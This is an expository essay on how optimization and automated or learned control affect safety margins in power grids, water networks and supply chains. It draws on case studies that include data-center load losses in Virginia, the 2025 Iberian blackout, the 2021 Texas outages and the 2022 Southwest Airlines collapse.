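Each part of this interaction was reasonable on its own. Automatically reconnecting a line restores service quickly after a brief fault, and counting dips protects computers from an unreliable supply. The counting rule can run on large central battery systems or on small ones in each rack, so data centers with different hardware can react the same way.

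The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60, and operators brought the voltage back to its usual range. But NERC warned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of this much demand.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. After another 230-kilovolt line failed in northern Virginia, data centers drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect, according to PJM, the region's grid operator. Total demand on its system fell by about 3,800 MW. This was a small cascade because the first disconnection triggered the second, whereas in 2024 most of the data centers had reacted to the same voltage dips. PJM brought supply and demand back within required limits in nine minutes.

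In May 2026, NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) recommended seven actions to grid companies, including collecting data centers' protection settings, installing fault recorders and adding the combined loss of data centers to the contingencies that planners study. The alert does not make these actions mandatory.

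FERC ordered enforceable standards on July 16, six days before the larger event. The first set passed NERC's final ballot in October and covers sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM (2026) wants to keep data centers connected during ordinary disturbances, but NERC's minimum requirements for this are not due until 2027. Twenty 45 MW sites would also fall below the size limit, yet they could remove 900 MW of demand at once if they used the same counting rule.

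People, not learned controllers, set the 50.2 Hz limit that caused the German problem and the three-dip rule that caused the 2024 loss in Virginia. Both cases show that many devices reacting identically can create a danger that nobody sees when checking one device. This danger could be harder to find with learned controllers. NERC found out about the three-dip rule by talking to data-center owners, but the owner of a learned controller might not know that a third dip would change its behavior. Engineers would have to test the software on many sequences of dips to discover this.

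### Remedies and their costs

Staggered thresholds cost little if engineers include them from the start. Suppose Germany's 9 gigawatts were divided into nine equal groups with different thresholds. With a surplus of 2 gigawatts, two groups would switch off and the frequency would stop rising. But retrofitting old equipment is slow and expensive. The owners with the lowest thresholds also lose output most often, and a gradual response shares the reduction more fairly. Clean Energy Wire reports that inverters now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, and that this has helped stabilize the grid in real events.

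Random delays give operators more time. If the 1,000 devices in the example each wait a random time of up to ten minutes, the grid loses 100 MW a minute instead of 1,000 MW at once. The smart appliances in the OPA study likewise resumed postponed use at random times. But delays do not reduce the total loss, and equipment that must protect itself from a voltage dip cannot wait minutes. Random delays are better suited to reconnecting devices and shifting demand.

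Limiting how quickly devices may change their power use (their ramp rate) also slows a shared reaction. Roozbehani and colleagues expect such limits on customers to stabilize prices. The limits also make customers less able to help when wind or solar output changes suddenly, and the researchers did not measure this trade-off. NERC recommends ramp limits for reconnecting large loads. At 50 MW a minute, for example, 1,500 MW of data centers would take half an hour to reconnect, and some would have to run their backup generators longer.

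Using different models can make the largest failures much rarer, but only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose ten suppliers each control 100 of the 1,000 devices, and each supplier's model fails independently on 1 percent of days. The chance of losing all 1,000 MW on the same day becomes negligible, but the chance of losing at least 100 MW rises from 1 percent to almost 10 percent. Engineers also have to check ten models instead of one, and some models will perform worse than the best. If all ten suppliers train on the same records or in the same simulator, their models may still fail together. In the simulation by Krause and colleagues, customers would accept different prices, but the same low price still led many of them to buy at once.

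Device owners bear much of the cost of these measures, while most of the benefit goes to other users of the grid. Fining risky behavior may not fully solve this problem. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, a small fine on planting trees helped a great deal when every cell of the forest had its own owner, though the result still fell short of the best possible. With only a few owners, fines did little good and sometimes reduced the forest's total value. Germany instead required specific settings and had grid operators pay for the retrofits, so solar owners had less reason to resist.

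## Water networks and supply chains

Water utilities keep hours of supply in tanks, and manufacturers and retailers keep days or weeks of stock. A power grid stores little of what it delivers, so its operators have only seconds or minutes to respond when many devices react to one signal. Stored water and stock can keep one failure from causing others, but they cost money, so optimizers tend to reduce them. Learned controllers have cut pumping costs and stock levels with little visible harm on ordinary days, but few published results come from emergencies.

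### Why the cheapest pipe layout is a tree

A pipe twice as wide carries about six times as much water for the same loss of pressure but costs much less than six times as much. One large pipe is therefore cheaper than two small ones with the same total capacity.

Suppose a reservoir supplies two districts, each 3 km from it and 1 km from each other. District A needs 64 liters per second and district B needs 36. A kilometer of pipe costs $0.1 million times the square root of its capacity in liters per second, so quadrupling the capacity doubles the price.

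| Layout | Cost | If the main to A breaks |
|---|---|---|
| One main to A, with a branch on to B | $3.6 million | Both districts lose all supply |
| Separate mains to A and B | $4.2 million | A loses all supply |
| Main to A carries 82, main to B carries 18, and a link carries 18 from A to B | $4.4 million | 18 percent of the supply remains |
| Two mains of 100 each, and a link of 64 | $6.8 million | Both districts keep full supply |

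The last layout contains a loop and survives the loss of any one pipe. Removing the second main and shrinking the link saves $3.2 million, or 47 percent, but a single break can then cut off everyone.

The third layout has a loop and costs more than either layout without one. Water can reach B by two routes around the loop. If the designer moves some of the flow to the cheaper route, that route's pipe gets larger and its cost per liter falls, so each further shift saves more than the last. The designer can keep shifting flow until one pipe carries nothing, then leave that pipe out. For a single demand pattern with every pipe working, the cheapest layout tends to be a tree, in which each customer has only one route to the source.

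Designers keep loops in the network by adding conditions to the design, such as enough water for fire hoses, a minimum pipe width, or full supply after any single break, which is the water equivalent of the N-1 rule. A minimum width is weaker than the N-1 condition because it keeps the second main in the plan but may leave it too small to replace the first if it breaks.

### Todini's resilience index

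Simulating every possible break in every candidate design takes a long time, so designers often use a simpler measure. Creaco, Franchini and Todini (2014), in *The combined use of resilience and loop diameter uniformity*, describe the resilience index that Todini proposed in 2000. For a network without pumps, it is

I = Σ qᵢ(hᵢ − hᵢ*) / (Σ QₖHₖ − Σ qᵢhᵢ*)

Here qᵢ is the demand at point i, hᵢ is the head there, and hᵢ* is the head that customers need. Qₖ and Hₖ are the flow and head at source k. Head, measured in meters, combines pressure and elevation. The index is the share of the surplus power leaving the sources that remains when the water reaches customers. Friction in the pipes uses up the rest.

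If water leaves a reservoir at 60 meters and arrives at 45, and customers need 40, the index is 5/20, or 0.25. If a pipe breaks and water has to take a longer route, friction can use up another 5 meters before the pressure becomes too low.

But the index does not count the routes by which water can reach each district. In the cheapest layout above, a wider main might raise the arriving head to 55 meters and the index to 0.75, yet a break in that main would still cut off both districts. Creaco and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which multiplies the share of pipes that belong to a loop by the average uniformity of pipe widths within the loops. This measure is zero for a tree, a network with no loops. In a simple test network, designs optimized for both measures coped better with the closure of a section than equally expensive designs optimized for the index alone.

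In *Reliability Indicators for Water Distribution System Design*, Atkinson, Farmani and colleagues studied the cost of reliability on Anytown, a standard test network that needs expansion. They simulated a day of average demand with one pipe closed at a time. For some designs, they also sought high flow entropy or more surplus pressure at the worst-served point. Flow entropy rises when water reaches each point by several routes in similar amounts.

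| Goals besides low cost | Resilience index | Cost | Pipes whose closure causes low pressure within a day | Age of the oldest water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience index | 0.18 | $11.15 million | 6 | 39 hours |
| Resilience index | 0.21 | $14.47 million | 6 | 43 hours |
| Resilience index and surplus pressure | 0.20 | $14.52 million | 3 | 44 hours |
| Entropy and surplus pressure | 0.14 | $13.14 million | 2 | 51 hours |
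| Entropy and surplus pressure | 0.16 | $20.06 million | 0 | 84 hours |

Raising the index from 0.18 to 0.21 increased the cost by 30 percent without reducing the number of critical pipes. The design with two critical pipes was cheaper and had the lowest index of the five designs. Eliminating the effects of those two pipes cost another $6.9 million. The extra capacity also kept water in the network longer, which can reduce water quality.

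Cyriac and Chacko note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pressure Optimization in Water Distribution Networks* that too much surplus pressure wastes energy and makes pipes more likely to fail. A controller that lowers the pressure reduces the margin that the index measures, but it may also prevent bursts.

Loops can be affordable in new networks. *Enhancing reclaimed water distribution network resilience* (2024) estimates that a looped design for recycled water would protect up to 91,700 cubic meters from disruptions over 50 years, or about 1,800 a year. The looped network would cost slightly less overall than continuing to use tap water, so the project can cover the cost of its loops, although they may still make it more expensive than a network without them.

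### Learned pump control

Electricity is a water utility's main operating cost, and its price can vary widely over a day. *Real-Time Scheduling of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2023) used a peak price almost five times the off-peak price in its tests. A controller can save money by filling the tanks when electricity is cheap and drawing them down when it is expensive. It can also appear to save money by leaving the tanks emptier than they were at the start, but this only postpones the pumping.

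The researchers prevented this by penalizing the controller if the tanks held less water at the end of the day than at the start. With a large fixed penalty, the tanks almost never lost water over the day, and pumping cost about $242 a day. A softer penalty cut energy costs by up to 11 percent, and the researchers report that it did not lower tank levels in the long term. But the penalty depends only on the volume at the end of the day, so a controller can run the tanks low in the afternoon and refill them later without being penalized, as long as pressures stay acceptable.

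Autodesk Research's *Revolutionizing Water Management* reports a smaller saving of about 4.5 percent, the vendor's own figure, averaged over every day of 2020. The developers also tested their controller with unusual demand and starting conditions, and introduced it gradually alongside existing methods.

*Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, by Islam, Yao and colleagues, gives the clearest figures on violations of tank-level limits. The researchers trained a controller on D-Town, a test network with 11 pumps and seven tanks, and penalized it when a tank's level fell outside the range of 20 to 80 percent full. In a simulated week, six of the tanks were within that range 76 percent of the time on average. Adding a supervisor with fixed rules that could override the controller raised the figure to 85 percent and reduced the average size of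 the violations by about a third.

The supervisor raised the average cost score from 0.168 to 0.218. The researchers call this increase modest, but it is 30 percent on their scale, which does not translate directly into money. The supervisor's rules also accounted for only one of two tanks that shared a group of pumps, so the other tank's time in the safe range fell from 98 to 83 percent.

Other tests show that learned control need not reduce margin. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a pump controller trained for resilience instead of low cost achieved a higher and steadier resilience score than standard rules based on tank levels. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues, 2025) describes a conventional method that plans for a range of errors in the demand forecast and the network model. On a model of the Danish town of Randers,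 this method stayed within limits better than ordinary predictive control at a comparable cost.

Some designers do not let AI manage storage. *WaterAdmin* (2026) describes AI agents that run a simulated water network, except for the pumps connected to its tanks, which follow fixed rules. This protects the tanks from the agents' mistakes, but it also means the experiment cannot show how well the agents would manage a reserve.

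Tests with burst pipes or faulty sensors appear to be much rarer than tests with varying demand, and Islam and colleagues leave stress scenarios to future work. A controller that has never encountered a burst might respond as if demand had risen and pump harder, which would help customers but also push more water out of the break. If a level sensor sticks at a high reading, such a controller may leave the pumps off until the tank is empty. A simple fixed rule would fail in the same way, but engineers can detect the stuck sensor by checking whether the reported level changes in line with the measured flow.

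### What a fuller tank buys

*The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) describes a real water utility where operators fill the tanks before the daily peak and then let the water level drop, which keeps the water fresh. The tanks hold 16,000 cubic meters when the water is 10 meters deep. Operators keep at least 3 meters of water, or 4,800 cubic meters, for unexpected situations.

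Suppose the town uses 400 cubic meters an hour. If the pumps fail when the tanks are at their lowest, the reserve lasts 12 hours. The tanks keep the failure from reaching customers if engineers restart the pumps within that time. Now suppose a learned controller saves energy by letting the level fall to 1 meter. The reserve then lasts only 4 hours.

If repair times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 6 hours, the chance that a repair takes longer than the reserve lasts is

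P(repair takes longer than T) = e^(−T/6)

Lowering the reserve from 12 hours to 4 raises the chance that a pump failure at the worst moment will cut off customers from 14 percent to 51 percent, almost four times as high. A trial without a pump failure would show only the energy saving.

Donâncio and colleagues propose a training score that deducts points when the water level falls below 3 meters. A controller trained this way might still use some of the reserve if doing so gained enough points elsewhere, whereas a fixed limit would prevent this.

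The timing of the savings also matters. Tanks that operators fill before the morning peak and draw down during the day are likely to be low by late afternoon, when the North American records showed blackouts are much more frequent than late at night. A controller that draws the tanks down further in those hours would therefore leave less water in reserve when the pumps are more likely to lose power.

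### Stock as margin

Stock in a supply chain serves the same purpose as a tank in a water network. Suppose a fire closes a parts factory for 30 days. Each firm after it in the chain depends on the one before and holds 10 days of stock. The first customer uses up its stock and then stops for 20 days. The second stops for 10 days, and the third does not stop. The firms after the factory lose 30 days of production in total.

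If each firm holds only 5 days of stock, five firms stop, for 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 days. Halving the stock from 10 days to 5 therefore raises total lost production from 30 days to 75. A smaller cut, to 8 days, raises it to 42.

Retailers and manufacturers usually choose stock by weighing shortages against leftovers. If each missing unit costs b and each leftover unit costs h, the best stock level S satisfies

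P(demand ≤ S) = b / (b + h)

With b = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the firm should hold enough stock to meet demand in 90 percent of periods. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best stock level is about 126. A better forecast that halves the standard deviation lowers it to 113. Shortages are as frequent as before but half as large on average, so the forecast improves everyday performance at no apparent risk. But if an unforeseen event raises demand to 200, the firm is short by 87 units instead of 74.

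Hart Nibbrig et al. (2025) describe two sources of resilience in supply chains: reserve stock and the flexibility to change production or reroute goods. They note that researchers typically plan for a predefined set of disruptions. As in grid planning, this leaves out disruptions that nobody specified in advance.

### How a supply network can collapse

Shortages can also spread because firms invest too little in reliable suppliers. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models an economy in which each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. Each link between a firm and a supplier works with probability x. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can itself produce.

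The chain ends at firms that need no specialized suppliers, because they use generic inputs or have stock. All of these can produce. For a firm d steps from the end of the chain, the probability of being able to produce is

r_d = (1 − (1 − x·r_(d−1))^n)^m, with r_0 = 1

The product x·r_(d−1) is the chance that a particular supplier can produce and deliver. The inner expression gives the chance that at least one of the n suppliers does so, and raising it to the power m requires this for every input. With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the formula gives these shares of firms able to produce:

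| Chance that a link works | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 90% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 42% | under 0.1% | 0% |

In a very long chain, the share of firms that can produce drops from 79 percent to almost zero as x falls just below 27/32, or about 0.844. In short chains the decline is much more gradual. Stock is one of the things that end a chain, so cutting it could make chains effectively longer and bring them closer to a sudden collapse.

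The firms in the model also choose how much to spend on making their links more reliable, for example by checking unclear orders or finding backup suppliers. A single planner would never leave x close to the threshold, because a little more spending would raise output enormously. Elliott and colleagues prove that separate firms do end up there over a whole range of costs. Each firm pays for its own links, but much of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers. When more firms can produce, competition also lowers profits, which weakens their reason to invest.

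A network in this position copes well with separate accidents at individual firms. But a small shock to all links at once, such as tighter credit or slower courts, pushes x below the threshold before firms can adjust their spending. As with the separately owned forest plots, decisions that make sense for each owner leave the whole system badly protected.

The sudden collapse depends on firms needing several inputs from particular suppliers. If firms could buy from any supplier still able to produce, 92 percent of them would be producing at x = 0.80, and that share would fall smoothly as x fell. If each firm needed only one specialized input, 94 percent would be producing at x = 0.80 in a very long chain, and the share would decline to zero at x = 0.5 without a jump.

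Some evidence supports these assumptions. Elliott and colleagues cite research showing that when a natural disaster hits one supplier, its customers' other suppliers also lose business, whereas they would gain business if the suppliers were substitutes. They also describe strikes at two General Motors parts plants in 1998, which closed 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants and cut the company's earnings by $2.83 billion. In 2000, a fire at a Philips chip plant cost the phone maker Ericsson hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. These cases show that shortages can spread, but the model does not measure how close any real economy is to the threshold.

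### Learned inventory control

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that by October 2025 managed orders for every product that the Chinese company Alibaba sells directly on its shopping site Tmall. A neural network sets a target stock level for each of more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The system then orders the difference between that target and the stock already in the warehouse or on its way.

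Earlier attempts were less successful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning matched strong conventional rules only after extensive tuning, and that specialized rules often beat it. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Amazon improved such software by building in known features of good ordering rules.

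Alibaba measured the effect of its system in three ways:

| Period | Comparison | Change in how long stock is held | Change in stockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Pilot on 10 percent of imported products, compared with the rest | 9.5 days less | Down 0.83 percentage points |
| April 2025 | Simulation of the previous methods under the same conditions | 1 day less for imported products, 2 days less for domestic ones | No distinguishable change |
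| July and August 2025 | Imported products a year earlier | 20 percent less | Not noticeably worse |

The pilot result is unusually good because Alibaba chose products whose stock was badly managed. The April comparison is more representative. Alibaba estimates that it reduced stock by 350 million yuan out of an assumed 5 billion, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital.

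Whether the savings justify the lost margin depends on how often disruptions happen. Over ten years the savings add up to 133 million yuan. Suppose there is one disruption in that time, during which Alibaba could have sold all the missing stock. The company would still gain overall unless its lost profit exceeded 38 percent of that stock's value. This may be a reasonable trade for most goods, but a shortage of medicines or baby formula could harm customers much more than it reduces the retailer's profit.

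The results provide little evidence of how the software would perform in a long disruption. Xie and colleagues chose July and August as relatively calm months without major promotions. Alibaba retrains the software about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so the training data no longer includes a shortage that ended four months ago. The training simulation also assumes that each order arrives after a fixed time. The researchers warn that the software may hold too little stock if delivery times are highly random, as many were in 2020 and 2021.

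During the COVID-19 shortages, Alibaba used an earlier learned system that covered only some products and dealt with suppliers who delivered less than ordered. Xie and colleagues do not report how well it performed, and their later system is too new to have been tested during the pandemic.

The measure of stockouts could also hide a large failure. It is the share of days on which a product runs out, averaged over products. As with the 1,000 devices, the average is the same whether 1 percent of products run out each day or all of them run out on the same 1 percent of days. In one set of Alibaba's tests, the training goal gave a 1 percent reduction in stockouts the same weight as a reduction of about two days of stock. It gave no extra weight to long or simultaneous shortages, whereas a risk-averse objective would.

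### Comparison with power grids

| | Power grid | Water network | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before a failure spreads | Seconds to tens of minutes | Often hours, while tanks last | Days or weeks, while stock lasts |
| Substitutes | Other lines take over at once but may overload | Other pipes, if there are loops | Other suppliers, if the input is standard |
| Main evidence on failures in these studies | Decades of blackout records | Simulated faults on test networks | Theory, individual cases and company averages |

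Storage gives people time to notice a controller's mistake and take over. It helps less when the scarce resource is staff or vehicles, as when Southwest Airlines' operations collapsed in December 2022, because nobody can store a crew's working hours. It also protects least against the longest disruptions, since a pump failure that lasts a week will empty even a full tank.

Water networks have a further advantage over grids. When a water pipe breaks, the other pipes carry more water and lose more pressure, but unlike overloaded power lines, they do not normally disconnect, so customers receive less water. In *WaterAdmin*'s simulation, customers receive their full demand at a pressure of 60 pounds per square inch (psi) or more. Below that, the share they receive is the square root of the pressure divided by 60, so at 15 psi they get half. This gradual decline makes a cascade of failures less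 likely, although very low pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes.

The evidence on very large failures is much weaker for water networks and supply chains than for power grids. Researchers have fitted tail exponents to hundreds of blackouts, but the pump and inventory studies mostly report averages over days or months. Islam and colleagues simulated one week, and Xie and colleagues compared average stock and stockout rates. Atkinson and colleagues counted the single pipe breaks that cause low pressure, but did not measure how often pipes break or how many customers lose supply. None of the three studies estimates a tail exponent or how often a very large failure would occur, so we cannot tell from them whether learned control has made such failures more likely.

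## What investigations of large failures found

The pump and inventory studies rarely include an emergency, but official investigations reconstruct real ones in detail. Three examples are the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the Texas power failure of February 2021 and the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022. Investigators attributed none of them to a learned controller. Better control would probably have helped in Spain and at Southwest, where spare capacity existed but nobody could use it in time, but Texas had too few working power plants.

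| Question | Spain and Portugal | Texas | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was margin low because of cost? | Possibly in part | Possibly | Probably, according to the pilots' union |
| Was the trigger outside the hazards planned for? | The speed of the voltage rise was | Mostly not | No |
| Did automatic action spread or contain the failure? | Spread it within Spain and Portugal, but helped protect the rest of Europe | Operators' manual power cuts did both | Scheduling software helped spread it |
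| Would faster or better control have helped? | Yes | Only somewhat | Yes |

### How Spain and Portugal lost power

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down completely. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. According to the briefing on their final report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by voltage that was too high.

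Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces it raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a transmission line does both. Its net production is roughly

aV² − bI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and a and b depend on the line. If the current falls by half, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up, although by the usual measure of overload they have plenty of margin.

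The trouble began with two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. The panel traced the first, at 12:03, to power converters in southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, at 12:19, was a slower swing between the Iberian Peninsula and eastern Europe. Operators followed standard procedure, which included reconnecting transmission lines and reducing exports to France. This damped the oscillations but also lowered the current on many lines, so the voltage rose.

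The table shows what happened next. Most of the figures come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's report. The figures for the final losses come from Digital Substation.

| Time | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output, and small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | About 700 MW of generation |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW of generation |
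| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW of generation |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect | 928 MW of generation |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects | |
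| 12:33:29 | Total blackout | 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal |

By 12:33:18, the lost generation was less than a tenth of the demand that lost power 11 seconds later. Each disconnection made the next more likely because most Spanish renewable plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant that reduces its output by 500 MW also absorbs about 100 megavars less reactive power. The voltage then rises and disconnects more plants.

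Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed, but it was meant for shortages of generation. Bialek notes that cutting off customers reduced the current on the lines again and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Some plants also disconnected too early. According to Digital Substation, at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules. But the automatic disconnection from France helped keep the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe.

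### Why the margin was low

Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, while the European limit is 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of at most 5 kV before generators could disconnect, compared with at least 15 kV under the European limit. But voltages were still below 420 kV at 12:32, so a stricter limit alone would not have warned operators a minute before the cascade. Operators also needed equipment that could stop a rapid rise in voltage.

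Conventional power plants are the main source of continuous voltage control. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten for this purpose. The number finally connected was the lowest since the start of the year, according to the government findings quoted in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Few were in the south, where much of the solar power was, and plants elsewhere could do little to help there because voltage has to be controlled largely locally.

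Running more conventional plants would have cost money because a plant that runs only to control voltage displaces cheaper energy, as Strategic Energy explains. After the blackout, Red Eléctrica kept more of these plants running. This had cost €711 million by the end of April 2026, or 2 percent of the electricity system's total costs, according to *Red Eléctrica unveils a new suite of measures* (2026), a statement from Redeia, the operator's parent company. If spending at that rate prevented one such blackout every ten years, preventing each one would cost about €7 billion.

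Operators also have a financial reason to keep this kind of margin small. In November 2026 Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, cut Red Eléctrica's performance bonus for 2025 by 84 percent, partly because the operator had used so much gas to stabilize the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). This does not show that the operator accepted a lower margin to save money before the blackout, and ENTSO-E's summary does not list cost-cutting as a root cause.

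The margin was also low because some plants did not meet their obligations, although Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that its daily calculations always assumed they did. The panel found that several large generators had reached their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time, and they faced no financial penalty for this. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reported that such shortfalls had also occurred before April 28. An optimizer that relied on the official obligations would have made the same mistake as the operator, though a model trained on the plants' actual performance might have caught it.

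Some of the missing margin would also have been cheap to provide. Renewable plants could have controlled voltage, but Spanish rules did not require it. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the operator had noticed this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. By the end of April 2026, plants with a capacity of 14.5 gigawatts, including 6 gigawatts of renewables, were adjusting their reactive power on instruction. Redeia believes such measures must be fully adopted to end the expensive extra use of conventional plants. Better control could therefore make the grid both cheaper and safer than it was in the year after the blackout.

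### Whether anyone could have foreseen the blackout

Redeia calls the blackout "unprecedented, unforeseeable and multifactorial". UKERC argues that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Both are partly right. High voltage on sunny days with lightly loaded lines is a familiar problem, as are oscillations. But the standard remedy for the oscillations made the voltage problem worse, and no emergency plan could stop a cascade driven by rising voltage.

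The grid had also met the N-1 rule that morning, according to Digital Substation. As in the OPA simulations, following the rule did not protect it from a combination of failures.

Assigning blame was outside the panel's mandate and is up to the Spanish authorities. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the CNMC planned to close about fifty cases in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that by early December 2026 the CNMC had calculated only the first of the minor penalties.

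### Equipment that operators switched by hand

Spain also controls voltage with *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators switched them by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected. Connecting the rest could have lowered the voltage, but operators did not have time to choose which reactors to switch and then connect them. The first reductions in output and the large disconnections near Badajoz were 76 seconds apart.

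In the panel's simulations, larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. The panel recommended switching the reactors automatically. This is the clearest evidence in the three cases that more automation would have made a very large failure less likely. Automatic switching would also have reduced the need to pay for extra plants, because the reactors were already installed.

The investigation's findings are weaker evidence for learned control. A fixed rule could connect a reactor whenever the local voltage stays above a limit for a few seconds, and engineers could check that rule much more easily than a neural network. A learned controller might be better at choosing among many reactors or anticipating a voltage rise, but the investigation did not test this.

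Speed also helps only if the controller responds to the right problem. Load shedding acted within seconds and failed. The first oscillation came from fast automatic converters, and one of the panel's recommendations was to smooth rapid changes in power output. For example, solar plants may cut output abruptly when prices turn negative, which makes the voltage jump if they run at a fixed power factor. Software that responded to prices faster could save plant owners money but make these jumps worse.

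### Texas, February 2021

From February 8 to 20, 2021, severe cold disabled power plants across Texas and neighboring states. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half the record winter demand, was unavailable on the main Texas grid. Operators in the region cut off 23,418 MW of demand to prevent a wider collapse. Over 4.5 million Texans lost electricity, in some cases for four days, and at least 210 people died, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

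Although the cold was extreme, FERC and NERC found that 81 percent of outages caused by freezing occurred at temperatures *above* the unit's stated design temperature, as quoted in FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. A planner who trusted the stated temperatures would have counted on plants that could not run. The margin was smaller than the official figures suggested, as it was with the Spanish generators' reactive power.

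Cold weather was also a known hazard. This was the fourth such event in ten years to endanger the grid, although the unplanned outages were more than four times as large as in 2011, the previous worst case. More than 20 Texas power plants had no plans for protecting equipment from winter weather, despite recommendations to have them. Skipping this protection saves money in every mild winter, so the pattern resembles highly optimized tolerance (HOT), in which a system is underprotected against rare hazards. But a hazard that returns every two or three years is not rare, and these findings do not establish why the owners skipped the protection.

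Power and gas failures also made each other worse. Many power plants burn gas, while gas wells and processing plants need electricity. When grid operators cut off customers, they also cut off some gas facilities that supplied power plants. Such cuts can lead to further cuts, as in a cascade. If each megawatt cut removes the fuel for b megawatts of generation, the total cuts are 1/(1 − b) times the initial shortage. A 100 MW shortage leads to 125 MW of cuts at b = 0.2 and 200 MW at b = 0.5. A power-grid model that treats the gas supply as fixed would leave out this increase.

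Better control could have kept the gas facilities connected. It might also have shared the outages more fairly, because operators struggled to rotate them among customers without overlapping with automatic load shedding. But no control software could have scheduled the missing 34,000 MW. Forecasters had predicted severe cold, so a more accurate forecast would probably have made little difference unless plant owners had prepared their equipment.

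### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

A winter storm disrupted many US airlines just before Christmas 2022, but Southwest's operations kept getting worse after the storm passed. The airline canceled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation.

The official record has less on the cause than in the other two cases. The US Department of Transportation (2025) noted in a later order that the government's $140 million penalty concerned refunds, flight notices and customer service. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, gave the most detailed account of the collapse in his Senate testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. The union had a dispute with management, so its judgments about blame need more caution than its description of the software.

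Southwest used one program to reroute aircraft and passengers and another to assign crews. The first took little account of where the crews were, so it could produce a plan that no available crew could fly. The second planned for pilots and flight attendants separately, and those plans could conflict with the first program's. When flights were canceled at short notice, schedulers had to start again. They lost track of crews and began assigning them by hand, while crew members waited on the phone for hours.

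The crew software was good at planning future changes but could not record changes that had already happened, the airline's chief operating officer explained in Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*. A simple model shows why such a system can cope with ordinary storms and then fail suddenly. Suppose the software takes T hours to make a recovery plan, and any new cancellation in that time makes the plan useless. If cancellations arrive at random at an average rate of r per hour, then

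P(plan is still valid when finished) = e^(−rT)

When the calculation takes half an hour, 61 percent of plans are usable at one cancellation an hour, but fewer than 1 percent are usable at ten an hour. Cutting the calculation to five minutes would raise the second figure to 43 percent. A real system would decline less sharply because schedulers can often repair a plan instead of discarding it, but faster software would still help.

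The airline had enough pilots overall. Between 1,000 and 2,500 a day were traveling as passengers to reach other assignments, and Murray reports that nearly all the canceled flights had an assigned captain and first officer. The airline also flew 517 aircraft empty to get planes and crews back into position. As with the Spanish reactors, the control system could not use the resources that were available.

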